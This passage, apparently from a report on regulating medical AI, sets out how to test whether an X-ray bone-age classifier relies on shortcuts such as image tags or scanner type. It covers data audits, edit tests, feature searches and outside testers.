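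**The data audit.** Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method called G-AUDIT, which gives each property two scores. Utility measures how much knowing the property A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for uncertainty, and the score is scaled so that 1 means the property determines the label. Detectability measures how well a network can identify the property from the image. A property is a likely shortcut if both scores are high and it is medically irrelevant to the label.

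In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the riskiest properties were the year and the original height and width of the image. Drenkow and colleagues think these may indicate the camera or clinic. Original height had a detectability of 0.89, even though every image was resized to the same dimensions. Its utility was only 0.05, roughly the score of a yes-or-no property that matches the label in 63% of images when the two classes are equally common. Even a link this weak could matter. The researchers added an artificial mark with a link of similar strength and trained a classifier on the marked images. Its AUROC was about 0.2 lower on images with the link reversed than on images with the original link. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly imperceptible marks in experiments with hundreds of trained models.

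A detector can use young bones to infer that an X-ray has a tag, so Drenkow and colleagues can train a separate detector for each label. But this fails if every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag and no other X-ray does. Each detector could then be right every time by always giving the same answer, so the tag would seem perfectly detectable even if masking had removed it from every X-ray. The audit also doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses the tag.

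By the earlier calculation, the edit tests would support the 1% limit if the classifier's answer changed for none of 300 children, and the 5% limit if it changed for none of 59 borderline children. If one child in ten is borderline, the tester needs about 600 children to find 59. The tests take little computation, since the classifier only has to score a few thousand images.

**Accuracy where the link is broken.** The developer also needs to measure accuracy on real pre-puberty X-rays without tags and real X-rays of older children with tags, since an ordinary trial might leave these out. If accuracy is around 90%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 140 X-rays of each kind. If only one in a hundred older children's X-rays has a tag, finding 140 means looking through about 14,000 of them. It may be easier to find a hospital that uses tags differently.

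A feature search limited to the five logits of 59 classifiers with planted tags would take about 37 hours of computing and 15 hours of viewing, while a search of every channel in the last layer would take many months. Both also need classifiers without tags, to measure false alarms. The logit search is good enough only if its measured sensitivity is high. Cinà and colleagues suggest letting developers choose their explanation technique but requiring them to justify the choice. That would work well here. For a claim about the tag alone, a developer with good edit tests could reasonably leave out the feature search.

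An outside tester needs only the classifier's outputs to run the edit tests and measure accuracy on new X-rays. These tests matter most, so a laboratory independent of the developer should run them on images the developer has never seen. A feature search requires the network's weights, and planting tags also requires the training program and data, so the developer may have to do both, with settings agreed in advance. Even a regulator's staff can have difficulty getting access to data. Three of Drenkow's seven co-authors work at the FDA, but only Johns Hopkins University had access to the patient data in their study. For every test, including any that failed, the file should record who ran it, who paid for it and what access they had.

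If the model's weights change, the edit tests and accuracy measurements must be repeated. The data audit remains valid until the data or labels change. The search's measured sensitivity remains valid only while the network's design, the training method and the search itself stay the same. Hospitals may also introduce new tags without any software update, so someone has to watch for them. Da Silva and his collaborators recommend regular third-party audits after a device goes on sale, and these could include a check for new tags.

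### The same file for scanner type

The file is weaker support for a claim about scanner type, because nobody can erase the scanner's effects from an image. The data audit is still useful if the hospital recorded which scanner took each X-ray. The record of testers stays the same, but the developer has to repeat tests whenever a hospital buys a new kind of scanner.

The edit test weakens most because a tester can imitate a scanner's noise, sharpness or contrast but may miss some other trace that the classifier uses. X-raying the same children on two scanners would be a more direct test, but it would expose them to extra radiation with no medical benefit.

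The developer therefore has to rely more on comparing real images from different scanners, but the patients scanned on each may also differ. Adebayo and colleagues cite the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues as showing that a network relied on scanner type, although that study could not separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of other variables.

The feature search is also weaker here, because a viewer may not recognise a scanner's traces in a picture. The developer can still measure the search's sensitivity by running it on classifiers trained on data in which one scanner took all the pre-puberty X-rays.

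With this evidence, the developer could claim that accuracy differs by less than, say, two percentage points between the listed scanners for similar patients. That may be enough for a regulator, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the classifier ignores the scanner.

### Finding properties that nobody has named

Most of the file is useful only after someone has thought of the property. A data audit covers only recorded properties, and an edit test covers only those someone chose to edit. Masking whole regions doesn't require a named property, but it shows only which regions the classifier uses, not what information it takes from them.

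A feature search can show something nobody had suspected, as when the search for "king crab" produced images of people holding the crab. Babic and colleagues' main objection to explanations also applies less to it, because the search runs the classifier itself instead of a simpler imitation. The regulariser can still distort the result. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo suggests developing explanation tools that probe models for faults instead of imitating them. A feature search can do this if edit tests follow.

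A search used this way takes little time. For one bone-age classifier, searching the five logits takes less than an hour of computing, and someone can look through the pictures in 15 minutes. If one of them seems to show a ruler, the tester adds rulers to the edit tests. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary edit test, and a missed shortcut does no harm as long as nobody presents the search as evidence that the classifier has no shortcuts.
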